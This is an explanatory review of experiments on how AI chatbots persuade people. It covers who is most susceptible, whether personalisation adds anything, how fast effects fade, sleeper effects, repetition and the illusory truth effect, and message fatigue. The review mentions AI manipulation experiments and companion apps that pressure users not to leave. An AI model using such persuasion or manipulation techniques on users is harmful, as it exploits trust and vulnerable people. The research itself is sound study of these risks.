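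Lin and colleagues used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits people into groups, to find which traits best predicted the size of the chatbots' effects. In Canada, the most important trait was trust in AI, and people who trusted AI more were more affected. In Poland, it was age, and older people were less affected. Education was among the roughly 20 traits in each search but wasn't the most important in either country. The researchers call these analyses exploratory, and each used data from only part of an experiment, so trust and age are worth testing again but aren't settled findings.

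Another experiment suggests that trust itself matters. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics in three rounds of messages. It was less persuasive to people whom researchers had led to see it as politically biased. This is stronger evidence than a correlation with general trust in AI, because people who trust AI differ from others in many ways. But the experiment concerns trust in one chatbot's fairness, which is different from trust in its competence.

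The main evidence on personality comes from Talk2AI, a project in which 770 people each had four conversations with a language model about topics such as climate change. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) found that people reported changing their opinions more if they trusted language models, were agreeable or extraverted, or enjoyed thinking hard (a high "need for cognition"). A statistical model based on people's traits and their engagement in the conversations explained about a third of the variation in reported opinion change.

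The word "only" in the title is too strong for this evidence. Everyone in the study talked to an AI, so there was no control group to show whether agreeable people would have reported more change anyway. The study also relied on people's own impressions of how much they had changed. Agreeable people may say a conversation changed their minds partly out of politeness, and extraverts may just enjoy the conversation more.

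If chatbots persuade mainly with facts and arguments, they may most affect people who pay attention to arguments. This could explain the result for need for cognition, which is surprising if one expects people who enjoy thinking to resist a chatbot.

### Do people in some countries comply more?

In Akbulut and colleagues' manipulation experiments on public policy and health, Indian participants were more likely than UK or US participants to commit to an action or give up money, even though fewer of them became much more convinced of their original view. Across four outcomes in each of three subjects, India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in only five of 12.

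These comparisons combine everyone in each country, including the third of participants who read information cards and never talked to a chatbot, so they can't show that Indians are more susceptible to manipulation by AI. As with the older and younger people in the email example, the chatbot could have less effect in the country where more people sign.

The tasks also differed. Each country had its own three policies, such as a reform of farm subsidies in India, and Indian participants chose between different investment funds than participants elsewhere. The researchers varied the tasks to keep them realistic, but this makes it harder to tell whether differences in the results come from the populations or the questions. Akbulut and colleagues conclude only that results from one country may not hold in another.

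Lin and colleagues' experiments raise the same problem. In each one, chatbots argued for opposing sides, and the researchers measured how far apart the two groups of participants ended up on a 0-to-100 scale.

| Experiment | Gap between the groups | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| US, Harris or Trump | 2.9 points | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canada, Carney or Poilievre | 10.0 points | 7.5 to 12.6 |
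| Poland, Trzaskowski or Nawrocki | 9.9 points | 6.7 to 13.2 |
| Massachusetts, psychedelics measure | 22.7 points | 17.0 to 28.5 |

Each gap combines shifts in opposite directions. In Canada, for example, people moved 4.6 points towards Carney after talking to the pro-Carney chatbot and 5.2 points towards Pierre Poilievre after talking to the pro-Poilievre one.

The gaps in Canada and Poland were more than three times the gap in the American presidential experiment, but the largest gap was also American, in the experiment on a Massachusetts ballot question about psychedelics. The subject of the conversation therefore seems to matter more than the country. Most Americans had firm opinions about Trump long before 2024, while few had thought much about a ballot question on psychedelics. The Massachusetts figure covers only the 193 people without extreme views on the measure, which makes it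 larger than a figure for everyone would be.

Study design also explains part of the difference. Half of the American conversations about the presidential election dealt with the candidates' personalities, which worked less well than discussing policy. The policy conversations produced a gap of about 3.8 points, still well below the Canadian and Polish results. When the researchers told the Canadian and Polish chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the chatbots lost most of their influence, and the gap fell to 4.2 points in Canada and 2.2 in Poland. Without facts, the chatbot that argued for Karol Nawrocki even moved his own supporters 3.3 points towards his opponent.

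### Does personalising a message help?

The strongest results in favour of personalisation come from studies that compare messages matched to the recipient with mismatched ones. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had an AI model write political messages that appealed to liberal or conservative values. People rated messages that fitted their politics as more persuasive and were willing to give more to politicians who used them. For each standard deviation more liberal a person was, they were willing to give about $2 more out of $100 to a politician who used the liberal messages instead of the conservative ones. Messages about fairness and loyalty accounted for most of the effect.

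*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) also found that political advertisements were more persuasive when tailored to people's personalities. In a 2025 experiment on online debates led by Francesco Salvi, GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive than human opponents only when it had personal details about the other person, such as their age and politics. This suggests that the details helped, but to establish that, GPT-4's leads with and without them would have to differ by more than chance.

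Personalisation has shown much less benefit in studies that compare it with a good generic message. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on whether teachers should share their social and political views in class. GPT-4 argued against each person's position in one of four ways: with a generic message, with a message based on the person's survey answers, in a six-turn conversation where it argued directly, or in one where it encouraged people to find their own reasons to change. All four moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, with no clear advantage for personalisation or conversation. The researchers had expected the generic message to do worst and the conversation that encouraged people to find their own reasons to do best.

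Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more between personalised and generic messages. If a generic message moves people by 3 points, a personalised one would have to move them by at least 5, or two thirds more, before the experiments could be expected to show a difference. The results rule out a dramatic benefit from personalisation, but not a much smaller one that would still be useful to a campaign.

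*The Levers of Political Persuasion* provides better evidence about small benefits because it was a much larger study. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added less than half a point, which is at most about 5% of the average effect of the versions they tested.

Lin and colleagues tested personalisation in Poland. The ordinary chatbot was told which candidate each person preferred, how likely they were to vote and which issue they cared about. Another version had instructions to ignore this information and give reasons that would suit anyone. The gap between the opposing candidates' chatbots was 9.9 points with personalisation and 8.4 without. The confidence interval for this difference is wide, ranging from a 2.9-point reduction with personalisation to a 6.0-point increase.

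The same experiment shows how easily a striking result can turn up among many comparisons. Among supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski, his personalised chatbot raised the stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points compared with his opponent's, while his generic chatbot lowered it by 0.8. That difference was significant, but the pattern was reversed among Nawrocki's supporters, where his personalised chatbot lowered the likelihood by 2.0 points and his generic one raised it by 2.4. A reader who saw only the Trzaskowski result might conclude that personalisation gets supporters to the polls, but no obvious theory predicts that it should help one candidate and not the other.

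Several differences in design could explain why the studies disagree:

- Matched messages have an easier comparison to beat when the alternative is a message written for somebody else. Liberals may dislike a conservative message more than they like a liberal one.
- Matz and colleagues relied on ratings of persuasiveness and stated willingness to give, which are weaker evidence of a change of mind than the before-and-after opinions that Argyle, Hackenburg and Lin and their colleagues compared.
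- A chatbot can adapt to a person's replies without any background information, so a profile may add little to what it learns in the conversation. This can't explain Argyle and colleagues' result for single messages, which had no replies to adapt to.
- "Personalisation" can mean a psychological profile, a list of demographic facts or a person's own account of their views. A model may also guess wrongly about which argument suits a given profile. Argyle and colleagues mention an alternative, used by Tappin and colleagues, which is to test many messages first and let the data show which ones work on whom.

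Personalisation could work against the persuader. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues had people debate a controversial topic with a chatbot that started on the opposite side. The people hardly changed their opinions, while the chatbot moved a good deal closer to theirs. Both moved somewhat more when the chatbot had personal information. The study, with 266 people in three groups, was too small to estimate the effect on people precisely. Developers train chatbots to please their users, so a chatbot with information about someone's beliefs may use it to agree with them.

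Current evidence suggests that a campaign with a strong factual message would gain little from having an AI model rewrite it for each reader. Personalisation might matter more for choosing what to offer or getting someone to open a message, but these experiments did not test either.

### Children, older people and people in distress

These experiments recruited adults who were willing to take online surveys, so they largely missed the people regulators worry about most. In the published reviews of Lin and colleagues' *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee pointed out that someone who chooses to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). People who avoid chatbots, or who don't realise that one is trying to persuade them, might react quite differently.

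The Polish result suggests smaller effects on older people's political opinions, but it would be risky to assume the same for fraud or health advice. Older people who take online surveys are probably more comfortable with technology than their peers, and long-held political views may be harder to change than a belief about whether a call from the bank is genuine. A test of older people's susceptibility to scams would need to use scam-like requests and recruit participants offline.

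The experiments described here provide no direct evidence about children. Results from adults are a poor substitute, because children have less experience of advertising and fraud and may not understand that a friendly chatbot can serve a company's interests. AI had more effect on people who knew less about an issue, which is a reason for concern, but that finding comes from adults who knew slightly less about a policy.

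People in distress are also hard to study this way. Akbulut and colleagues leave the exploitation of vulnerable people to future work, along with mental health, companionship and romance. The experiment on companion apps that try to delay a goodbye came closest to these subjects, but its participants had known their companion for only 15 minutes. Someone who has confided in the same companion every night for a year has much more to lose by closing the app. Researchers couldn't ethically pressure such a person, but they could compare how people with different levels of loneliness or distress respond to harmless requests, if they recruit enough participants to detect a statistical interaction.

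## How long does the effect of one message last?

Most of the attitude change from one chatbot conversation usually disappears within months, although researchers have detected a small part of it five to ten months later. They can describe the loss by the share of the change that remains or by the half-life, the time it takes for half of the change to disappear.

The retained share is the later effect divided by the first effect. To calculate it, researchers have to question the same people both times, including the control group. If a conversation puts people 10 points ahead of the control group at first and 4 points ahead a month later, the retained share is 40%.

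The half-life is the time an effect takes to halve. If the effect always shrinks at the same rate, one retained share is enough to calculate it:

half-life = delay × log(0.5) / log(retained share)

If 40% of the effect remains after 30 days, its half-life is about 23 days. The 10-point effect would fall to 5 points after 23 days and 2.5 points after 45.

### Follow-ups of AI conversations

The shortest delay, three weeks, comes from a side experiment that Velez and colleagues ran before their eight-week test of stealth persuasion. They gave people an incentive to discuss social media with a chatbot, which either presented it favourably or gave a balanced account. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations more than the balanced one. After three weeks the difference was 0.101, or 60% of the original. The 95% confidence interval for the later difference runs from about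 0.02 to 0.18, so the share retained could be anything from less than a fifth to all of it.

The one-month figures of 36% and 42% in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* come from two rounds of conversations with GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues used ten political issues in one round and several hundred in the other, so the similar results suggest the choice of issues didn't matter much. They included only people who answered both initially and a month later, so these figures are retained shares in the strict sense.

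In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed, and a chatbot argued against it with evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later.

The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In September 2026, the researchers contacted the people who had discussed policies with AI systems or human persuaders, and 2,782 of about 4,050 rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations (median ten). AI had originally moved these people by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, and 1.9 points remained (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

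About 14% of AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect, but these shares are too uncertain to show that AI's effects last longer. Given the confidence intervals for the later effects, either share could be as high as 26%. There is stronger evidence that AI was still more persuasive, with a lead of 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4), down from 5.6. Some people had discussed the same policy in more than one study, so these results don't all reflect a single conversation.

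| Conversation | Delay | Retained share | Half-life, if the rate were constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, with AI | 3 weeks | 60% | 4 weeks |
| Political issues, with GPT-4o | 1 month | 36% to 42% | 3 to 3.5 weeks |
| Conspiracy theories, with AI | 2 months | about 100% | no measurable loss |
| Policies, with several AI models | 10 months (median) | 14% | 15 weeks |
| Policies, with human persuaders | 10 months (median) | 5% | 10 weeks |

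Only one of these projects followed up on a costly act. About four and a half months after the Save the Children experiment, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus and again let them donate any part of it. In the original experiment, Claude had increased donations about three times as much as professional canvassers had, but at the follow-up neither had a detectable effect. Claude's lead over the canvassers was 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so probably no more than about a third of its original 14.7-point lead remained.

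This doesn't undo the first result, because the charity keeps the money from the first day whatever donors feel later. But it suggests that a fundraiser can't count on one conversation to produce a second gift months afterwards.

### Fast loss, then slow loss

A constant half-life doesn't fit these figures. If the effect shrank each month to between 36% and 42% of its previous size, only 0.004% to 0.02% would remain after ten months (0.36¹⁰ and 0.42¹⁰), so an effect of 12.9 points would fall to about 0.002 points at most. Even after five months, only 0.6% to 1.3% would remain. The actual figure was about 14%, so the effect probably fades quickly at first and slowly later.

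A simple model splits the effect into a permanent part and a temporary part. If 14% of the effect is permanent and the other 86% has a half-life of 17 days, about 39% remains after one month and 14% after ten months. The 14% permanent share and the 17-day half-life were chosen to fit those two figures, so the match isn't evidence that the model is right. The model also predicts that about 50% remains after three weeks, which is compatible with the social media result, but 21% after two months, far below the result for conspiracy theories.

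The average effect may fade more slowly over time even if the effect on each person does not. The average would follow the same curve if one in seven people changed their minds permanently and everyone else gradually returned to their earlier views within weeks.

The figures may also not lie on a single curve, because they come from different experiments. The people in the one-month follow-up had talked for about nine minutes on average with GPT-4o, which used a variety of strategies. Those in the longest follow-up had talked mostly with newer models that concentrated on facts, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Perhaps the second group's conversations had more lasting effects. To find out, researchers would need to measure the effects of the same set of conversations after several delays.

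### Political advertising

The effects of political advertisements seem to fade faster than those of AI conversations. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, 2011) tested about $2 million of television and radio advertising for Texas Governor Rick Perry early in his 2006 re-election campaign. They randomly chose when the advertising started in each media market and how much television advertising to run there, and polled about 1,000 registered voters a day.

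An advertising volume of 1,000 gross rating points means that the average person in the audience could have seen an advertisement about ten times. Washington Monthly (2012) reports that this volume raised Perry's vote share in the polls by 4.73 percentage points in the week it aired. A week later the effect was −0.17 points, which is practically zero. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials of social policy, estimates that the advertising cost less than $5 per vote gained, but little of that gain might remain a week or two later.

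In *How Quickly We Forget*, Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013) found that the effect of advertising faded less completely in the 2000 presidential election. They compared the amount of advertising in different places with surveys of voters, and estimated that the effect had a half-life of about four days, though a small part lasted at least six weeks. In the 2006 races for governor, the Senate and the House of Representatives, the initial effects were larger but had half-lives of only one to two days, and they detected no lasting effect. The researchers didn't assign the advertising at random, so these estimates depend more on their statistical models than the Texas results do.

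The presidential figures also suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly. About half of the advertising effect that remained on election day came from ads in the final week, and half from ads in the five weeks before it. If the campaigns had advertised evenly throughout and the effect had a constant half-life of four days, those earlier weeks would have contributed only about 30%.

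An effect that lasts a few days can still change an election if people vote before it fades. Hill and colleagues also examined county voting records and found that the short-lived effects influenced votes. For a campaign that can afford only one advertisement or conversation per voter, the date may matter as much as the wording. A petition organiser has an easier task, because people can sign as soon as the conversation ends.

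Several differences between advertisements and AI conversations could explain why their effects fade at different rates. An advertisement usually lasts less than a minute and requires no response from the viewer. In an election, opponents also run their own advertisements, while few people in the AI experiments would have heard a planned reply to the chatbot. Hill and colleagues point out that voters who are still persuadable late in a campaign tend to be those who think least about politics, whose new opinions may be the least stable.

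### When influence grows with delay

Sometimes a message becomes more persuasive over time, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. Suppose a voter reads a leaflet that makes a convincing accusation against a candidate, then learns that the candidate's opponent paid for it. The voter dismisses the accusation at first. Weeks later, the voter remembers the accusation but no longer connects it with the opponent, and starts to believe it.

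Carl Hovland and colleagues first described the effect in American soldiers who watched an army propaganda film during the Second World War. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who hadn't was larger after nine weeks than after five days. Later researchers had trouble repeating the result. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) calls the effect "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate".

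Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) combined 72 sets of data in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*. Researchers had measured opinions right after the message and again an average of about two and a half weeks later. Some messages came with a reason to distrust them, such as an unreliable source or a note that the conclusion was false.

| What people received | Average change between the two measurements | 95% confidence interval |
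|---|---|---|
| A message from a credible source | −0.21 SD | −0.27 to −0.15 |
| A message with no information about the source | −0.11 SD | −0.21 to −0.02 |
| A message with a reason to distrust it | +0.08 SD | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| No message | +0.08 SD | −0.02 to 0.20 |

Distrusted messages gained a little influence over time, while trusted ones lost some. People who had received no message shifted just as far in the same direction as those who had received a distrusted one, so the gain isn't good evidence of a delayed effect. Kumkale and Albarracín call this a relative sleeper effect, because the distrusted messages only kept their influence better than the trusted ones.

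Comparing people with control groups at each point in time gives more favourable results. People who received a distrusted message were 0.19 standard deviations ahead of the control group at first and 0.30 ahead later. These averages come from partly different sets of experiments, and their confidence intervals touch, so the apparent growth may not be real.

The effect was clearer when people were able and motivated to think about the message, and learned only afterwards why they should distrust it. Under these conditions, persuasion grew by 0.25 standard deviations, significantly more than in the control groups. The message also had to be convincing in itself, and the reason for distrust had to be strong enough to cancel its effect at first. Pratkanis and colleagues propose that the message and the reason for distrust both lose influence, but the reason loses it faster, especially when it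 comes last.

If a company reveals only at the end of a chatbot conversation that a sponsor paid for the advice, users may discount the advice that day but follow it a month later. A warning at the start might work better, because people could discount each argument as they read it. None of the AI follow-ups above tested this, and the older experiments are small, with a median of 27 people in the groups that received a distrusted message.

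Weak arguments from credible sources may also gain influence over time, a sleeper effect reported in *How People Can Become Persuaded by Weak Messages Presented by Credible Communicators* (Albarracin, Kumkale and Vento, 2017). Users who trust a chatbot might be at risk of this, but that too needs a direct test.

### Why some effects last

An opinion can last after the person has forgotten the reasons for it. Hill and colleagues distinguish between people who update an overall judgement as each piece of information arrives and store the result, and people who store no judgement and form an opinion from whatever comes to mind when asked. A message can influence the second kind of opinion only while the person still remembers some of the message.

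In a 1995 study by Milton Lodge and colleagues, people read fictitious candidates' positions and later rated the candidates. Their ratings reflected all the positions, including ones they could no longer recall. But when another researcher spread the positions over several weeks, as a real campaign would, each week's ratings depended mainly on the latest position. Real voters may therefore store fewer judgements than the original experiment suggests.

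The sleeper-effect experiments also show that persuasion can fade more slowly than memory of the message. Among people who received messages from credible sources, memory of the content fell by 0.70 standard deviations, while agreement fell by only 0.21. The two figures come from different numbers of experiments, but the gap is large.

Psychologists call it **elaboration** when people think a message through by checking its claims and connecting them with what they already know. In theory, elaboration makes people more likely to store a new attitude. In Chong and Druckman's experiment on opinions about urban growth, most of the opinion change from strong arguments was gone after 21 days, except among the few people who most enjoyed thinking hard.

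In an experiment with a car advertisement that ended in a disclaimer, researchers told some people to imagine driving the car and write down their thoughts about each argument, to make them elaborate on the message. These people became more persuaded over time, by 0.59 standard deviations. People without these instructions became less persuaded, by 0.26 standard deviations, though that drop could be due to chance.

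Conversations with a chatbot should encourage people to think carefully about the arguments, because they have to read them and write replies. AI's long, fast messages may leave less time for that, but the ten-month follow-up found no sign that AI's effects faded faster than those of human persuaders.

A new fact can keep its influence if it changes how someone understands an issue. A person who learns that a supposed cover-up would have needed thousands of silent witnesses may find the theory hard to believe again, even after forgetting the chatbot's other points. This might be why the effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted. But support for a policy depends on many considerations, so one new fact can easily matter less once other considerations come to mind. Gerber and colleagues think the Texas advertisements worked mainly by priming, or bringing certain considerations to mind for a while.

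**Commitment.** People who have stated a view or acted on it may stick to it to stay consistent. In older experiments that Hill and colleagues review, attitude change often lasted longer when researchers had people write out their reactions or told them that their peers found the message convincing. However, giving was not detectably higher at the donation follow-up four and a half months later, even though Claude had persuaded more people to give something on the first day.

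### How follow-ups can mislead

People who come back for a second survey may not be typical. Suppose a conversation moves 1,000 people by 10 points on average, and only 600 return. The returners had moved by 12 points on average at first, and the others by 7. If the returners are still 6 points ahead of the control group, dividing 6 by the full group's 10 gives 60% of the effect remaining, but the returners kept only 50% of their original 12 points. How much of the effect lasted for the other 400 is unknown.

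In the social media experiment, the number of people in the analysis fell from 2,922 to 2,504, so the two published effects may differ partly because they were calculated in different groups. The one-month and ten-month follow-ups avoid this problem by calculating both effects only in people who returned. Their results could still be wrong for those who didn't return, if people who found the conversation memorable were more likely to answer a second survey. In the ten-month follow-up, nearly a third of people didn't return, but return rates were similar for AI and human persuaders, and AI's lead remained when the researchers adjusted for unequal dropout. The researchers hadn't registered the plan for this follow-up in advance, which gave them more freedom in how to analyse it.

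Asking the same question repeatedly can also change the answer. Someone who rated a policy at 70 right after a conversation may remember that number and repeat it a month later to seem consistent. A control group doesn't remove this problem, because its members repeat their own earlier answers, which were never shifted. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, participants also had to explain in writing why their attitude had or hadn't changed, which may have helped the new view last. The researchers then debriefed them, which could have had the opposite effect if it made people distrust what the chatbot had told them.

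In about half of the sleeper-effect experiments that questioned the same people twice, researchers held the second session in a different setting, often presenting it as an unrelated study, to reduce the influence of earlier answers. Researchers can also question only a random half of participants immediately after the conversation, then question everyone later. If the chatbot's effect after a month is 4 points among people who were questioned immediately and 2 points among those who weren't, then answering the first questions accounts for half of the 4-point effect.

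## Does repeating a message make people more or less willing?

Most of a message's effect fades within months, so a campaign usually has to contact people again to keep their support. A second or third message tends to help, and later ones help less. In some laboratory experiments, further repetition eventually lowered agreement. The response to each letter or email appeal also shrinks with repetition, but the total number of people who act can keep rising long after that decline begins.

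### Why agreement might rise and then fall

Psychologists usually explain the effect of repetition by two opposing processes. The first few times people receive a message, they get used to it, understand it better and see more of what its arguments imply. After that they have little left to learn, so they get bored or irritated and start to think of objections. Agreement rises while the first process is stronger (wear-in) and falls once the second becomes stronger (wear-out).

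Here is an invented example of how this could produce a peak. Suppose the first hearing raises agreement by 4 points, and each later hearing adds half as much as the one before. Boredom subtracts nothing at the first hearing, 0.25 points at the second, 0.5 at the third, 0.75 at the fourth and 1 at the fifth. The total effect after each hearing is then 4, 5.75, 6.25, 6 and 5.25 points, with a peak at the third. If boredom subtracted half as much, the peak would move to the fourth. A message repeated past its peak can still raise agreement more than a single hearing, as it does here after five hearings.

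Cacioppo and Petty (1979), in *Effects of Message Repetition and Position on Cognitive Response, Recall, and Persuasion*, tested how repetition affects agreement in two experiments. In the first, people heard a message one, three or five times in a row, or not at all. They then rated their agreement and wrote down the arguments they could remember. Agreement rose and then fell with more hearings, whichever position the message took. Memory couldn't explain this, because people who recalled more arguments didn't agree more.

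In the second experiment, people heard the message one, three or five times and listed their thoughts. With more repetition, agreement rose and then fell, while counterarguments became rarer and then more common. Off-topic thoughts kept increasing, which looks like boredom, but they were unrelated to agreement.

This fits the two-process account well, but people listed their thoughts after rating their agreement, so some may have listed thoughts that justified their rating. People also rarely hear a message five times in a row. Someone who gets the same appeal five times in a year has months to forget it in between.

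Repetition can also change how carefully people listen. In *The Effects of Personal Relevance and Repetition on Persuasive Processing*, Claypool, Mackie and colleagues (2004) tried to reconcile two earlier experiments. Repeating a proposal for compulsory final exams made students more sensitive to whether its arguments were strong or weak, while repeating a message about acid rain made people stop distinguishing between strong and weak arguments.

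Claypool's team suspected that the students cared about exams but not much about acid rain. They therefore gave everyone the exam message, but told some students that a faculty committee had prepared it for the university and others that high school pupils had made it for a psychology experiment. Hearing the message three times widened the gap between strong and weak arguments among students who thought the proposal was real, and narrowed it among the others. With 85 students spread over eight groups, the narrowing was borderline, but it was replicated in a further experiment.

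If this is right, repeating a weak argument can help the sender as long as the audience doesn't care about the issue, but people with something at stake will use the extra hearings to find the flaws.

### Is there a right number of repetitions?

Studies that pool many experiments also find a rise and fall, but the peak comes at very different numbers of repetitions. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A Re-Examination of the Mere Exposure Effect*, combined 268 curves from 81 articles on mere exposure, the tendency to like something more just because one has encountered it before. Liking rose with repetition, peaked at about 62 exposures, and then fell, according to Hassan and Barber (2021) in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*.

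The experiments on mere exposure mostly concern simple, unfamiliar things rather than arguments. Montoya and colleagues found the rise and fall for things people saw but not for things they heard. Cacioppo and Petty found it with a message people heard, so the two curves probably have different causes even though they have the same shape.

Schmidt and Eisend (2015) found in *Advertising Repetition* that attitudes in advertising experiments were most favourable after about ten exposures. Recall was still rising linearly at the eighth exposure. There are several reasons not to treat ten exposures as a rule.

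That is the peak of an average, and the effect of repetition depends on the conditions. *Want to get your brand 'on top of mind'?*, a summary on the marketing site New Neuromarketing, lists some of the differences that Schmidt and Eisend found. Repetition improved attitudes more when people weren't very involved with the product and when the exposures were spread out. Showing advertisements close together helped recall. A company that wants people to remember its name may therefore need a different schedule from one that wants people to like it.

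People in an experiment also see every advertisement the researchers show them, whereas people don't open every email they receive. If the charity from the earlier examples emails people who open 40% of its messages, it has to send 25 emails for the average person to read ten. Some people will read all 25 and others none, so no single number of emails puts everyone at the peak. The peak also describes attitudes rather than purchases. Someone may like an advertisement best on the tenth viewing but have bought the product after the second, or have decided by then never to buy it.

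### Repeated claims seem truer

Repetition can also affect whether people believe a claim. People rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before, even if they have learned nothing new about it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. They are often right to do so, because people tend to hear true things more often than any particular falsehood.

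*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, people judged repeated statements truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). Repetition increased belief in false statements about as much as in true ones.

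Few of these experiments repeated a statement more than three times, but Hassan and Barber repeated statements up to 27 times. They showed people obscure but true facts, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, and asked how interesting each one was. A week later, people rated how true those facts and some new ones seemed on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Times people had seen the fact | Truth rating, first experiment | Truth rating, second experiment |
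|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | not tested |
| 5 | 4.49 | not tested |
| 7 | 4.49 | not tested |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | not tested | 4.72 |
| 27 | not tested | 4.87 |

Ratings generally rose with more viewings, apart from a few slight dips, but the gains quickly became small. Hassan and Barber describe the growth as logarithmic, which fits better than a straight line, but the ratings level off even sooner. In the second experiment, the first viewing produced half of the gain from 27 viewings, compared with about a fifth on a logarithmic curve. They found no significant increase beyond nine viewings, but the two analyses included just 51 and 57 people, so small further gains are possible.

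The illusory-truth effect persists under some conditions that might be expected to remove it. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found it under both light and heavy exposure to advertising. In an experiment with highly implausible statements, described in The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, repetition raised belief for 53% of people and lowered it for 28%. The statements still seemed false on the whole, but a little less so.

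The tendency to find repeated statements truer mostly disappears when people think about accuracy as they first see the statements. In the results that Ye and colleagues pooled, the effect was 0.42 standard deviations when people first saw the statements during an unrelated task, and only 0.10 when they had to judge their truth straight away. This protection seems to last about two days. Clear signs that a statement was false, such as a correction or an unreliable source, reversed the effect, making repeated statements seem less true than new ones. Simple labels had no reliable effect, but there were only five results for them.

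These findings don't measure compliance. *The illusory truth effect* (Udry and Barber, 2024) reports that repetition also makes people more willing to share news headlines, which is closer to an act but still an intention. The effect on headlines is smaller too, at 0.17 standard deviations in Ye and colleagues' analysis. Trivia statements differ from most persuasive messages because they contain no request and have no particular source.

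Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The claim that microcredit had reduced poverty appeared one, three, five or seven times. Repetition seemed to make the claim itself more believable, but it also made people suspect that the speaker was trying to persuade them and trust him less, which lowered their belief. The researchers used a statistical model to separate these two effects, so the experiment supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

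### When people get tired or angry

That suspicion can lead to reactance, a resistance to feeling pushed. Repetition may also cause message fatigue, the feeling of having had too many similar messages. *Meta-Analytic Evidence That Message Fatigue is Associated With Unintended Persuasive Outcomes* (2024) combined 18 studies with 24,236 participants. People who felt more fatigue were less likely to intend to follow health advice and more likely to hold beliefs that contradicted it, with an average correlation of −0.25.

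That correlation is larger than most of those between message design and persuasion in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review, but it doesn't show what repetition does, because people can feel fatigued for reasons other than the number of messages they've received. Their unwillingness could itself cause the fatigue. A smoker who has no intention of quitting may be sick of anti-smoking messages after two, while someone who is trying to quit may welcome the tenth.

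Skurka and Keating (2024), in *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time*, showed people different daily amounts of advertising about distracted driving, or control messages, for nearly two weeks. The campaign advertisements made people think more about the message and feel more reactance than the control messages did, but they didn't produce more fatigue or change attitudes. The researchers also tested whether responses over the two weeks followed a straight line, levelled off, or rose and then fell. The only trend they found was a steady increase in anger with each exposure.

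This result fits poorly with the two-process account, which predicts that reactions should change as exposures add up. But the advertisements hadn't changed attitudes, so there was no persuasive effect for repetition to weaken. The experiment is better evidence about irritation, but the researchers tested several reactions for three kinds of trend, so a single significant result could be due to chance. If the rise in anger is real, it may take longer than two weeks to affect what people think or do.

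Repetition might also make some people more willing and others less, so a campaign that measured only the average could conclude that it had no effect. Harvard Chan School's *Lessons learned* summarises a 2023 experiment that repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. People who viewed scientific authority favourably found the messages easier to understand and less tiring with repetition, and their support for climate measures increased. Repetition made the messages harder to follow and more tiring for people who distrusted scientific authority, and their support fell.

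This makes it hard to plan messages for opponents. One conversation can change their attitudes a lot, but these climate results suggest that repeating the message could move some of them back toward their original views.

### Repeated appeals outside the laboratory

Households that get the same kind of letter for years provide some of the best evidence on repeated requests. *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions* (Allcott and Rogers, 2014) studied home energy reports from the company Opower. Each report compared a household's electricity use with that of 100 similar neighbours and offered tips for saving energy. The three trials covered 234,000 American households. Most recipients got a report every month or every quarter.

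Daily meter readings at one site show that households cut their use by 0.3 to 0.4 kilowatt-hours a day, a little over 1%, in the week or two after the first report. Their use then rose again, and those on the quarterly schedule had lost about half of the initial saving within two months. The next report prompted them to cut back again. The first four reports each reduced daily use by about 0.19 kilowatt-hours on average, but the immediate response to later reports was less than a fifth as large.

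Households reacted less to each new report over time, but their savings became more stable. A utility that looked only at those reactions might have stopped sending the reports after a few months. After about two years, Opower stopped the reports for a random group of households, and their savings shrank by only 10% to 20% a year. Households that kept getting reports saved 50% to 60% more in the following years than those that no longer got them. The reports may have kept working because they reinforced habits and prompted people to choose efficient appliances. Only about 2% of households opted out over the whole period.

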